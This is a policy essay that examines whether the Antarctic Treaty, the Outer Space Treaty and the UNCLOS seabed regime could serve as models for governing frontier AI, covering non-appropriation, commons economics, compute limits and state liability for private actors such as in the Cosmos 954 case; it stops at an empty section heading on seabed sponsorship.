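# Global Commons Treaties as Models for Governing Frontier AI

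## Three treaty regimes and the proposal to copy them for AI

A global commons is an area or resource outside the jurisdiction of any one state, such as the high seas or outer space. Three agreements set the rules for the best-known cases: the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which covers the deep seabed. All three limit ownership and military activity and provide for some kind of inspection. The seabed regime also requires its members to share the proceeds of mining. Since about 2020, some technology policy writers have treated these agreements, especially the Outer Space Treaty, as possible models for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

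The word "commons" fits the three places loosely. Shackelford (2020) warns in *The Future of Frontiers* that the label is not always accurate. Antarctica is an example, since seven states claim parts of it.

### Antarctica

The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty had to contain two disputes. Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of the continent, some of them overlapping, and other governments recognised none of these claims. The United States and the Soviet Union were also in the early years of a nuclear arms race that could easily have spread to Antarctica. Twelve countries had taken part in Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific programme of 1957–58, and in May 1958 President Eisenhower's government invited them to Washington. They signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, after what *Transparency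 and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) describes as a very short negotiation.

The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty deliberately left the territorial dispute unresolved. Article IV freezes the claims, so claimants keep their position, other states go on refusing to recognise it, and research continues regardless. South of 60°S, the treaty forbids military bases, military manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. States with a vote under the treaty may send observers to inspect any station, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The states inspect one another, with no international inspectorate. Press and McGee regard this as a breakthrough for its time, because the Soviet Union had persistently resisted on-site inspection of national facilities.

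The Antarctic Treaty has 58 parties, 29 of which are Consultative Parties with a vote (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The twelve original signatories have this status automatically. A later party must carry out substantial research in Antarctica, join the treaty's environmental protocol and then win the consent of every existing Consultative Party (Ferrada, 2026, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*); Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all failed to get that consent in May 2026. The treaty has a technical secretariat in Buenos Aires but no administrative body to oversee implementation (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Antarctic Treaty*). The Consultative Parties make decisions by consensus at regular meetings.

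### Outer space

Long-range missiles prompted the space talks. In August 1957 the United States proposed an inspection programme for rockets. The Soviet Union instead tested intercontinental missiles and, that October, launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In September 1960 Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly a space treaty similar to the Antarctic one, but the Soviet Union would not discuss it unless the United States gave up its overseas missile bases. It dropped that condition only after the two sides had signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. They still disagreed over whether the treaty should cover only the Moon and other celestial bodies, as the American drafts did, or ban weapons of mass destruction from all of outer space, as the Soviet version did. The United States accepted the wider ban, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1967.

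The Outer Space Treaty's military rules are stricter on celestial bodies than in orbit. States may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space, but conventional weapons in orbit remain legal. On celestial bodies, states also may not build military bases, test any type of weapon or hold military manoeuvres, according to *Outer Space*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under the non-appropriation rule in Article II, no state may acquire sovereignty over any part of space by claim, use, occupation or any other means.

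The Outer Space Treaty has 118 members, including every major spacefaring country. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* listed 115 in June 2024, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* shows that Uzbekistan, Latvia and Malaysia have joined since. This treaty too has no governing agency. States discuss space matters in COPUOS, a UN committee that has 110 members and decides everything by consensus. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the committee's June 2026 session ended without an agreed report, and therefore without an agreed agenda for 2027.

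### The deep seabed

The seabed talks started from the unsettled question of who owned the metal-bearing nodules on the ocean floor. A British expedition on HMS Challenger had found them in 1873, and by the 1960s mining them looked feasible, but only a few industrial countries had any prospect of reaching them. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, urged the General Assembly to put the seabed beyond national claims and use it for everyone's benefit, and fifteen years of negotiation followed.

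The outcome was Part XI of UNCLOS, which declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the "Area") to be the common heritage of humankind. This means that the Area belongs to humanity as a whole and its managers must run it for humanity's benefit. No state may claim sovereignty over the Area or its minerals, and states may use it only for peaceful purposes. Developed countries objected to some of these terms, and a further agreement in 1994 changed the financial and voting arrangements before the convention came into force that November. The United States has never joined the convention, but the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show 172 parties, the latest being Cambodia in February 2026.

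Unlike Antarctica and space, the Area has a regulator. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), in Kingston, Jamaica, issues contracts to explore and is meant to issue contracts to mine. Every party to UNCLOS sits in its Assembly. A Council of 36 members does most of the supervising. It reserves seats for large consumers of seabed metals, large investors in seabed work, exporters that mine the same metals on land, and developing countries with special interests, and uses the remaining seats to balance the regions. A commission of 41 experts reviews applications. UNCLOS also provides for the Enterprise, a mining operation that the ISA would run on behalf of the international community. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that delegates were still negotiating the rules for commercial mining in July 2026.

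| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | UNCLOS Part XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Existing claims frozen | No national appropriation | Common heritage of humankind |
| Inspection | By observers from Consultative Parties | Reciprocal visits to stations on celestial bodies | By the ISA |
| Military use | Banned, except support for peaceful work | No weapons of mass destruction in space; no military bases or tests on celestial bodies | Peaceful purposes only |
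| Benefit-sharing | Scientific results | General principle, no mechanism | Money and other economic benefits |
| Decision-making | Consensus of 29 Consultative Parties | No treaty body; UN committee works by consensus | Assembly and 36-seat Council; consensus first, then votes |

### How a frontier model is made

Building a frontier model requires chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. A handful of companies, most of them American, design these chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. AI developers and cloud companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which can draw as much electricity as a city. The chips provide compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models.

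The developer then carries out a training run. The model begins as a very long list of random numbers, called weights. The training program feeds it text, code and images in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks such as programming or mathematics problems, and the program reinforces whatever earned a high score.

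Engineers measure a run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. A common rule of thumb for the first phase is

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

The six in the formula comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. For a hypothetical but realistic model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would need about 35 days. One chip would need about 9,500 years, which is why frontier training takes place in very large installations that are hard to hide.

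The output is much smaller. At two bytes per weight, that model is a two-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. After testing, a developer may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, keep the model for internal use, or publish the weights for download. If it publishes them, it cannot recall the copies.

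Private companies develop nearly all frontier AI. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford University's AI Index, which Chesterman (2025) cites in *Silicon Sovereigns*. In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in the United States. Chinese companies are some months behind them and make the best models with downloadable weights. Each of these companies, and every data centre it uses on land, falls under some government's jurisdiction.

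### Harding's argument

Lawyers were drawing on the commons treaties for computing before anyone applied them to AI specifically. Shackelford's early 2020 article compared cyberspace with the seabed, space and Antarctica and looked for lessons that might carry over. But Shackelford also found the common heritage principle under growing stress and saw governments moving from UN treaties to regional and bilateral deals.

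In August 2020, Verity Harding argued that the Outer Space Treaty could be a model for governing AI. Harding had worked on policy at the AI company DeepMind and was beginning a research project at Cambridge on how societies had handled earlier technologies. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) relies mainly on the treaty's timing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed it in the middle of the Cold War, when the world was at least as dangerous as in 2020, and before anyone had walked on the Moon. The treaty is therefore a counterexample to the view that a global agreement on AI is impossible in a period of rivalry. Harding also defends the treaty's brevity, because the negotiators wrote down what they could agree on without waiting until they could foresee everything, so a basic framework was in place when the technology arrived. Finally, Harding credits President Kennedy's ambition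 to reach the Moon with spurring the policy response, and expects AI to need similar political leaders.

Harding acknowledges the treaty's weaknesses, doubting that it will last as a framework because its drafters did not expect launches to become cheap or companies to become space powers. Harding adds that nobody can simply superimpose past lessons on the present. But Harding concedes too much about companies. Article VI requires states to authorise and continually supervise the space activities of non-governmental bodies, so the drafters had at least considered private operators, if not one like SpaceX.

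Quartz, a business news site, took up the proposal and contrasted the firm prohibitions of 1967 with the vague AI principles that governments had so far adopted. It also printed a reply from Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation, who expected any fixed set of rules to be partly wrong or soon out of date and wanted a standing body with the power to adjust them. This counts against the Outer Space Treaty as a template and, if anything, favours something like the ISA, though the ISA's unfinished mining rules show that a standing body can be slow too. Khan's more fundamental objection was that rockets were rare in the 1960s, whereas businesses everywhere now ran on algorithms. Neither superpower had a Moon base to dismantle in 1967, but an AI treaty with real limits would require companies and governments to restrain something they already have and earn money from.

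Harding's book, *AI Needs You* (2024), discusses the space race alongside in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. According to the publisher, Princeton University Press, it rejects the popular comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. The space race is hard to separate from the bomb, however, because fear of nuclear weapons in orbit was a large part of the reason for the Outer Space Treaty. Harding draws on the willingness of US presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson to weigh national defence against international cooperation. The book calls AI a "blank sheet" for global norms, as space once was.

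The fullest reply comes from Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore. In a review of the book, Chesterman agrees that the public should have more say over AI but calls the examples "curious" ones for that purpose. Private interests now drive space exploration, and Elon Musk, who is also a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. Chesterman also argues that neither field was ever truly a blank slate. He notes how much of the story depends on exceptional leaders, and sees little prospect of such leadership from Washington under President Trump.

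Chesterman's point about private power matters most, because companies already have the kind of power in AI that they have only recently gained in space. In 1967 two governments controlled nearly everything the Outer Space Treaty restrained, and could bind themselves by signing. A government that signs an AI treaty must also get its companies to comply. This objection doesn't refute Harding's modest claim that rivals can agree on a dangerous technology while they are still rivals, but it does count against the stronger idea that the text they agreed on would suit AI. Some space specialists now doubt that the treaty still suits space. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the space institutions of the Cold War no longer work.

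### Copying a regime or copying a feature

People who want to learn from these treaties may want to copy a whole regime or only a single feature. Copying a whole regime would give frontier AI, or some part of it such as the largest training runs, a legal status like the seabed's, with an authority to license the activity and a duty to share the proceeds. Copying a single feature, such as letting parties inspect one another or requiring states to supervise private companies, would mean putting it into a treaty that leaves chips and model weights as ordinary property on national soil. A whole regime can be copied successfully only if AI resembles a commons in the ways that made the regime workable, while a single feature only has to work in its new setting.

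The history of the treaties favours the second. Press and McGee trace a line from Antarctic inspection to the Outer Space Treaty, then to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the missile treaty, which ended in 2019, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited bases and factories on each other's soil until 2001. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention still visit sites inside states' own borders. Inspection therefore does not require the site to be a commons. The arrangement did change, because chemical weapons inspectors work for an international organisation rather than a rival government. Attempts to carry over a larger set of provisions have done worse. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the common heritage principle to the Moon, and fewer than twenty states have joined, none of which launches its own astronauts.

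Still, a feature may depend on the rest of its regime. The ISA can promise to share mining revenue because, among its members, nobody may mine the Area without an ISA contract. Antarctic observers can inspect a station without first settling whose territory it stands on, because Article IV sets that question aside. A data centre in Texas is on undisputed US territory and has a private owner with trade secrets to protect, so an inspector would need the cooperation of both the government and the owner.

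## Non-appropriation, and whether anything in AI is a commons

Each of the three regimes stops states from acquiring the place it covers, but by different legal means. The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims. UNCLOS gives the deep seabed to humanity and puts an authority in charge of it. The Antarctic Treaty leaves old claims alone and bars new or enlarged ones. A drafter who wanted to borrow any of these for AI would have to find something in AI that resembles unowned territory, and there are few candidates.

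### A ban, a trust and a freeze

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty is a single sentence and contains no penalty. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, explain that it makes acquiring sovereignty legally impossible but does not restrict physical acts. A state may land on the Moon, build there and stay for decades without ever gaining sovereignty. The rest of the treaty protects those who do these things. In the text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Article I gives all states free access to space and free use of it, and Article VIII provides that sending an object into space does not change who owns it. A company that lands a rover on the Moon therefore still owns the rover, and the state that registered it keeps jurisdiction over it, but neither owns the ground beneath it.

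The seabed rules go further. Articles 136 and 137, reproduced in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, apply the ban to companies and individuals as well as states, and to the minerals as well as the seabed itself. All rights in the minerals belong to humanity as a whole, with the ISA acting on its behalf, so nobody can sell a nodule that is still on the seabed. Common heritage does allow private property in minerals, since a contractor that brings up a nodule under the ISA's rules may sell it. States may not recognise rights in minerals obtained any other way.

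Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959), a state that signs keeps any territorial claim it has made, any basis it may have for making one later, and its right to reject the claims of others. The United States and Russia have claimed no territory but maintain a "basis of claim", according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. The article also says that nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and that no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Britain builds a station in the sector that Argentina also claims, the station does nothing for Britain's case, and Argentina need not protest to protect its own. This removed the incentive to build stations as evidence of ownership, but only while the treaty is in force, and the claims would remain if it ended.

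### Who owns what a company digs up

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty covers territory but does not mention minerals. Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, found in the negotiating records that a French delegate had asked whether "use" of the Moon might include extracting minerals, which was then hard to imagine. The negotiators did not pursue the question. In 1969, during the seabed talks, some delegates observed that the non-appropriation wording of the space and Antarctic treaties did not prevent exploitation. Others objected that countries unable to mine would lose out unless an international regime governed the mining. Bird takes this exchange as serious support for the view that Article II permits the use of resources. It is fairly good evidence of how diplomats understood the words at the time, though these diplomats sat on a different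 committee and were debating the seabed.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to close the gap. According to NTI's *Moon Agreement*, Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and no state, organisation, company or person can own the surface, the subsurface or the resources in place. The parties also committed to setting up an international regime for mining when it was about to become feasible, but they have never done so. Martinez and Johnson count 17 parties after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in 2024, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

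While Washington was still deciding whether to join the Moon Agreement, the American lawyer Art Dula argued against it in *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty*. He said the agreement closely resembled the law of the sea and would discourage companies from exploiting space for profit. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider most of the criticism unjustified. They argue that agreed rules would help prevent conflict and attract the large investments that lunar mining needs. Azevedo (2023) likewise concludes that common heritage is still the best approach to space resources. The argument that agreed rules would attract investment has some force, because a mining company wants to know that other countries will respect its title. But very few governments have joined since 2010.

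Several countries have passed their own laws on space resources. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell the resources they extract in space, and declared that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed with similar laws. The reasoning is similar to the rule for fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but the catch belongs to whoever lands it. Russia has objected. *For All Mankind?* (2023) quotes a Russian statement to the legal subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN space committee, criticising attempts to legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals at the national level.

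The American reading then became the basis of the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration that the United States and seven partners signed in October 2020. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation under Article II. The accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. They apply only to governments' civil activities, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), so they do not cover companies or armed forces. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026).

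That is more than four times the membership of the Moon Agreement. Signing the accords places little burden on a government, so the number is better evidence about diplomacy than about mining. It still matters legally, because the way states apply a treaty affects how it is interpreted. The UN has not settled the question, and a working group on space resources was still meeting at its *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

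The accords also provide for safety zones around sites, where operators are supposed to notify one another and coordinate to avoid interference. Critics worry that a zone around the only accessible ice in a crater would give its operator most of the advantages of ownership without any claim.

A treaty that merely declared that no state may appropriate AI would leave a similar gap. Companies would still own their chips, their model weights and the income from both. A state that controlled most of the chips could keep others out without claiming anything.

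### Is space a commons at all?

People who call space a commons rely mainly on Articles I and II of the Outer Space Treaty. A 2019 United Nations paper for the space committee cites both articles to show that no state has jurisdiction over any part of space. An article in The Space Review treats Article II as an expression of *res communis*, the Roman-law category of things that everyone shares. The idea is older than the treaty, since the American lawyer Oscar Schachter wrote in 1952 that space and celestial bodies would be the common property of all mankind. In 1987 a UN commission on environment and development described space as a global commons.

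Martinez and Johnson reject the label "global commons" for space. None of the five UN space treaties contains the term "global common". Article I of the Outer Space Treaty does refer to "the province of all mankind", but the phrase describes the exploration and use of space, not space itself. They also argue that if nobody can own space under Article II, then humanity can't own it either. They cite an April 2020 executive order in which President Trump stated that the United States does not view space as a global commons, and a 2023 study that found less commons language in the space cooperation agreements of richer countries.

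Some of their other arguments are weaker, such as the claim that a global commons should be on the globe. Much of the dispute is over the term "global commons". Both sides accept that no state has jurisdiction over space and that every state may use it, which is enough to make it a global commons in the ordinary sense. Martinez and Johnson are right, though, that this does not imply that humanity owns space or that a mining company owes anyone a share. Such a duty needs a further agreement, which states made for the seabed but most refused for the Moon.

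Their most useful point for AI is that a commons is a social construct, whose authority depends on the community of nations accepting it. Bird quotes a similar argument from the 1969 seabed talks, where delegates answered the complaint that "common heritage" had no legal meaning by saying that no legal concept has any content before states adopt it. So even if AI is not naturally a commons, states could decide to treat it as one. But they would need reasons, and the states that now hold most of it would have to agree.

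### Three tests for a commons

Economists use a narrower concept, the common-pool resource. Such a resource is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Fish in the open ocean are the standard example. A crew that leaves young fish to grow can't be sure of catching them later, so every crew takes too many.

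Other goods combine the two properties differently. A private good, such as food, is rivalrous and excludable. A club good, such as a video subscription, is excludable but not rivalrous, because a new subscriber takes nothing from the others. A public good, such as the GPS signal, is neither rivalrous nor excludable. A global commons in the legal sense must also lie outside national jurisdiction, which depends on location rather than economics.

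| | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Outside national jurisdiction? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | No | Private |
| Unpublished model weights | No | Yes | No | Club |
| Published model weights | No | Hardly | No | Public |
| Training data | Mostly not | Partly | No | Mixed |
| Orbital slots | Yes | Not by law | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Risk of catastrophe | No | No | Its effects cross borders, but its sources are inside states | Public bad |

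**Chips** meet only the rivalry test for a commons. A chip being used for one company's training run cannot do another's, but the owner can lock the building, which stands on some state's territory. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, also classes compute as rivalrous and excludable. Moving the chips into orbit would change little, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty the company would still own its data centre and the state of registry would have jurisdiction over it.

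**Model weights** are not used up, since any number of people can run copies at once. They are a club good while a developer keeps them secret, but once it publishes them, it can hardly exclude anyone who has suitable hardware. If two countries are competing, a copy in the second country deprives the first only of its advantage, but that advantage may be what the first cares about most. This makes weights rivalrous in a way that a video subscription is not, and is one reason governments that could cheaply share a model may refuse to.

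**Training data** comes closer to the everyday idea of a commons, because much of it is ordinary writing on public web pages. Reading a page doesn't use it up, but the public web may be rivalrous in the long run. If people stop contributing to a free question-and-answer site because a model trained on it now answers their questions, later developers will find less there. Website owners can exclude developers to some extent by blocking their crawlers, demanding a licence or suing, and private records are even easier to withhold. The data also sits on servers inside states, and most of it has an owner under some country's copyright law.

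**Orbital slots** meet all three tests. Only one spacecraft can occupy a given slot at once, Article I of the Outer Space Treaty entitles every state to access, and orbit lies outside national territory. Martinez and Johnson add that these properties come in degrees. A satellite operator that has registered a position and its radio frequencies gets some protection from later arrivals. Colombia still disputes that orbit lies outside national territory. In March 2024 it declared that its segment of the geostationary orbit, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, is part of Colombia, according to *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, the Moon Agreement's entry in the Dutch database Verdragenbank.

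The risk of catastrophe is what economists would call a public bad, rather than a resource, and its absence is a public good. If a frontier model could cause a global disaster, one person's exposure would not reduce anyone else's, and no country could opt out.

There is, however, a way to turn the risk into a common-pool resource. Suppose that each of 100 training runs carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

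1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Each developer can truthfully say that its own training run adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk. If governments agreed to cap that total at 1%, ten runs that each added the full tenth would use up the limit, so every run would leave less room for other developers. The cap would work like a fishing quota, but a fishing quota depends on a count of the fish, and nobody can measure the danger of a training run to one part in a thousand. Governments would have to ration something they can measure, such as compute, and hope that it tracks the risk.

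### The argument that AI is common heritage

A claim that AI belongs to everyone does not have to rest on the economic tests. The seabed became common heritage because governments thought it fair, and a similar argument for frontier AI might go as follows:

1. People all over the world produced the text, code and images from which models learn, and public money paid for much of the underlying science.
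2. If humanity as a whole supplied the material for something, then humanity as a whole has a claim to it.
3. Frontier AI will affect everyone, including people in countries that have no developer.
4. Without a common regime, the few countries and companies that can build it will keep the gains and impose the dangers on everyone else.
5. States should therefore declare frontier AI the common heritage of humankind and have an authority manage it for the benefit of all.

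The first premise is broadly true, although the contributions are very uneven. Languages with few speakers online make up little of the data. Developers also contribute a great deal, including the engineering and the enormous sums spent on chips.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the least secure. Nobody made or owned the nodules on the seabed, so governments could assign them to humanity without taking them from anyone. But nearly every book and program in a training set has an identifiable author. If developers owe something for using that work, they seem to owe it to the authors, or perhaps to the public through taxation. Neither debt gives humanity title to the finished model, just as a historian's book does not become common property because its author learned from a thousand library books.

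One could reasonably argue for sharing some of the money because a model draws on nearly everyone's work at once, which makes individual contributions hopeless to trace and a collective claim the only practical one. But that argument doesn't establish ownership, which the second premise requires.

Few people would dispute that frontier AI will affect everyone. Being affected by a decision is a reason to have some say in it, and a state can grant that say without giving up property. American interest rates and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses also affect everyone, but nobody infers that the Federal Reserve or the laboratories belong to humanity.

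The fourth premise is closest to the argument Arvid Pardo made at the UN in 1967. According to Bird, Pardo warned that technology would soon let countries with enough capital reach seabed minerals, and that appropriation by those with the technological and military power would be disastrous. The prediction is at least as plausible for AI as it was for seabed minerals. But Pardo spoke before anyone had started to mine, so the governments that agreed not to claim the seabed gave up only a hope, whereas the home states of AI developers would have to hand over working businesses. The main space powers refused common heritage even for the Moon, where there was no business to hand over.

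### Private owners on sovereign soil

The obvious objection to the argument is that private companies own frontier AI and keep it on the territory of states. Ownership is the less serious of these two problems. Commons regimes allow private ownership of equipment and extracted resources, such as a rover on the Moon or a nodule in a ship's hold, but not of the territory or deposit itself. Published AI science is a little like an unowned deposit, but any developer can already use it freely, and the scarce things (the chips, the engineers and the secret methods) already have owners or employers.

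The objection based on location is harder to answer. Article 137 could put the seabed's minerals under the ISA because no state had authority over them. States already exercise authority over frontier models, so they would have to transfer it to give an AI authority the same power. They could do this by treaty, but they would be giving up sovereignty, whereas the seabed regime only required them not to acquire it. The objection therefore succeeds against calling AI a commons and against copying the ISA's kind of ownership. It does not rule out regulating AI jointly, since governments regularly make treaties about things within their own territory.

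Some writers avoid the problem by applying the idea of sharing to safety. Blomquist and colleagues examine whether AI safety is a global public good, something everyone in the world can enjoy without reducing it for anyone else. They list several statements from 2024 that point this way, none of which requires anyone to give up chips or models. Scientists meeting in Venice emphasised safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, by Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson and others, emphasised shared scientific understanding, and a report by Chinese researchers emphasised the ability to govern.

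A company that spends money on safety pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it will tend to spend too little. Governments are also tempted to let others pay. Blomquist and colleagues note an exception when a powerful state has so much at stake that it may provide the public good by itself. For example, the United States might enforce strict standards at home because a disaster would hurt Americans, and those standards would also benefit other countries. But acting alone could intensify a race between the great powers.

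They also acknowledge two difficulties. Safety research overlaps with work on capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, so a government may not want to publish it. And if everyone is responsible for safety, the few developers and states that could cause a disaster may avoid their own responsibility. They suggest building up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear and aviation safety, and making clear who is responsible at each level.

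Safety knowledge is also a different good from safety itself. Everybody can use a published method for testing models, but the method doesn't protect people from a developer that doesn't use it. If several developers could each cause a global catastrophe, the world is only about as safe as the least careful of them. Paying for more research will not fix that, because every capable developer has to meet some minimum standard and somebody has to check that they do.

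For this reason, the reply only partly supports using the commons treaties as models. It is right about what people share, but the treaties on space and the seabed are mainly meant to stop anyone from taking too much. The problem with a public good is that people contribute too little. Rules against appropriation do not make governments fund safety research or companies act on it. A duty to supervise and a right to inspect would help more, and neither depends on AI being a commons.

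### What an Article IV for AI could freeze

The Antarctic technique looks more promising, since it was made for a place where some states already had a stake. It worked because the parties disagreed about a legal question that scientists could ignore. Governments have similar disputes about AI, including whether one state may properly use export controls to keep chips from another and whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission. An AI treaty could provide that nothing done under it counts for or against anyone's position on these questions. China could then let foreign observers into a data centre without conceding that American chip controls are legitimate, and the United States could take part without dropping those controls. This provision would copy Article IV faithfully and would probably be useful, but it would not address the main source of rivalry,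 which is that one side is ahead.

A treaty limiting training compute would have to settle whether the leading country keeps its lead. Suppose that the largest training run in country A has used 10²⁷ FLOP and the largest in country B has used 10²⁶. If the treaty caps both countries at 10²⁷, B can catch up, so A will object. If it caps each at its present level, B has to accept second place for as long as the treaty lasts. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty spared governments this sort of choice. Chile could go on regarding its claim as valid and the United States could go on regarding it as void, without either having to concede.

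Even if B accepted the lower cap and both countries complied, the lead would not stay where it was. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. If both countries have the new methods, A's advantage is still tenfold, but both have much more capable models than the ones they agreed to freeze. If only A has them, its advantage has grown to eightyfold. If only B has them, A's advantage has almost disappeared.

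A territorial claim is different because it is a legal position, and a treaty can determine what affects a legal position. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed that a new station would have no effect on sovereignty, and so it has none, but governments can't cancel the effect of a better algorithm by agreement. A frozen claim in Antarctica also earns almost nothing, while a frozen lead in AI brings in money from customers who want the best model, and its holder can spend that money on more research.

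The difference would matter most if the treaty broke down. In Antarctica, the claimants would return to their 1959 claims, having lost nothing by waiting. After an AI freeze, each country would resume with whatever research and chips it had accumulated by then, and the one that had observed the freeze most strictly might be the furthest behind. Each party would therefore have a reason to prepare for the treaty's end while it was still in force, and the others would notice.

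Governments could instead limit a quantity that doesn't change while they measure it, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the compute used in a single run. Such a limit restricts an activity, as the later Antarctic ban on mining does, but still allows the lead in AI to change.

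## State responsibility for private companies

A treaty limit on training compute would bind governments, but companies do nearly all the training. International law normally holds a state responsible for a private firm's conduct only if the firm is exercising government authority or the state adopts the conduct as its own. The space treaties, by contrast, make states responsible for what their companies do in space. Under the seabed regime, a company can take part only if a state sponsors it, and the state's responsibility depends on how well it supervises the company.

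### From the company to the launching state

During the talks on the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies. Under the compromise, Article VI, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out (United Nations, 2002). A company that put a nuclear weapon in orbit would therefore put its state in breach of the treaty, even if no official had known about it. "The appropriate State Party" must authorise and supervise companies, but the treaty does not define "appropriate". It also leaves governments to decide what supervision involves, and most spacefaring countries use licences.

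Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes states liable for damage, and the Liability Convention of 1972 sets out the details. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states. The victim's government can claim full compensation from any of them, and the state that pays can recover shares from the others.

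If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, liability is absolute, so the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. If one satellite damages another, the claimant has to prove fault. Damage means death, injury, ill health, or loss of or damage to property, and the convention sets no limit on compensation. Governments make the claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If they have not settled after another year, either side can demand a three-member claims commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it.

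Jurisdiction under Article VIII depends on registration. The 1975 Registration Convention allows only a launching state to register an object. If an object has several launching states, they must choose one to register it. That state's law applies on board, but the other launching states remain liable.

### Cosmos 954

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. Health Canada's page *COSMOS 954* gives the contaminated area as 124,000 square kilometres. Canadian and American teams searched until October. They found some fragments that were radioactive enough to kill, and recovered an estimated 0.1 percent of the power source.

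Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), complains that Moscow gave no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor. Canada argued that radioactive debris which made land unfit for use was "damage to property" under the convention, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. The sums were as follows:

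| | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of the search and clean-up | 13,970,143.66 |
| Amount claimed | 6,041,174.70 |
| Amount paid | 3,000,000.00 |

According to *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill Law Journal, the claim was smaller than the cost because Canada asked only for its extra spending, excluding staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway. Canada also didn't ask for interest. The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980 and signed a settlement in April 1981, more than three years after the crash. The Soviet Union paid half the claim, or about 21 percent of the cost, without expressly accepting liability.

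This was a respectable result for a claim against a superpower during the Cold War, since Canada got money without going to court or setting up a claims commission. But the settlement left open whether contaminated wilderness counts as damaged property. The Soviet state also owned the satellite, so the case doesn't show whether a government would pay as readily for a private company's accident.

### Sponsorship on the seabed

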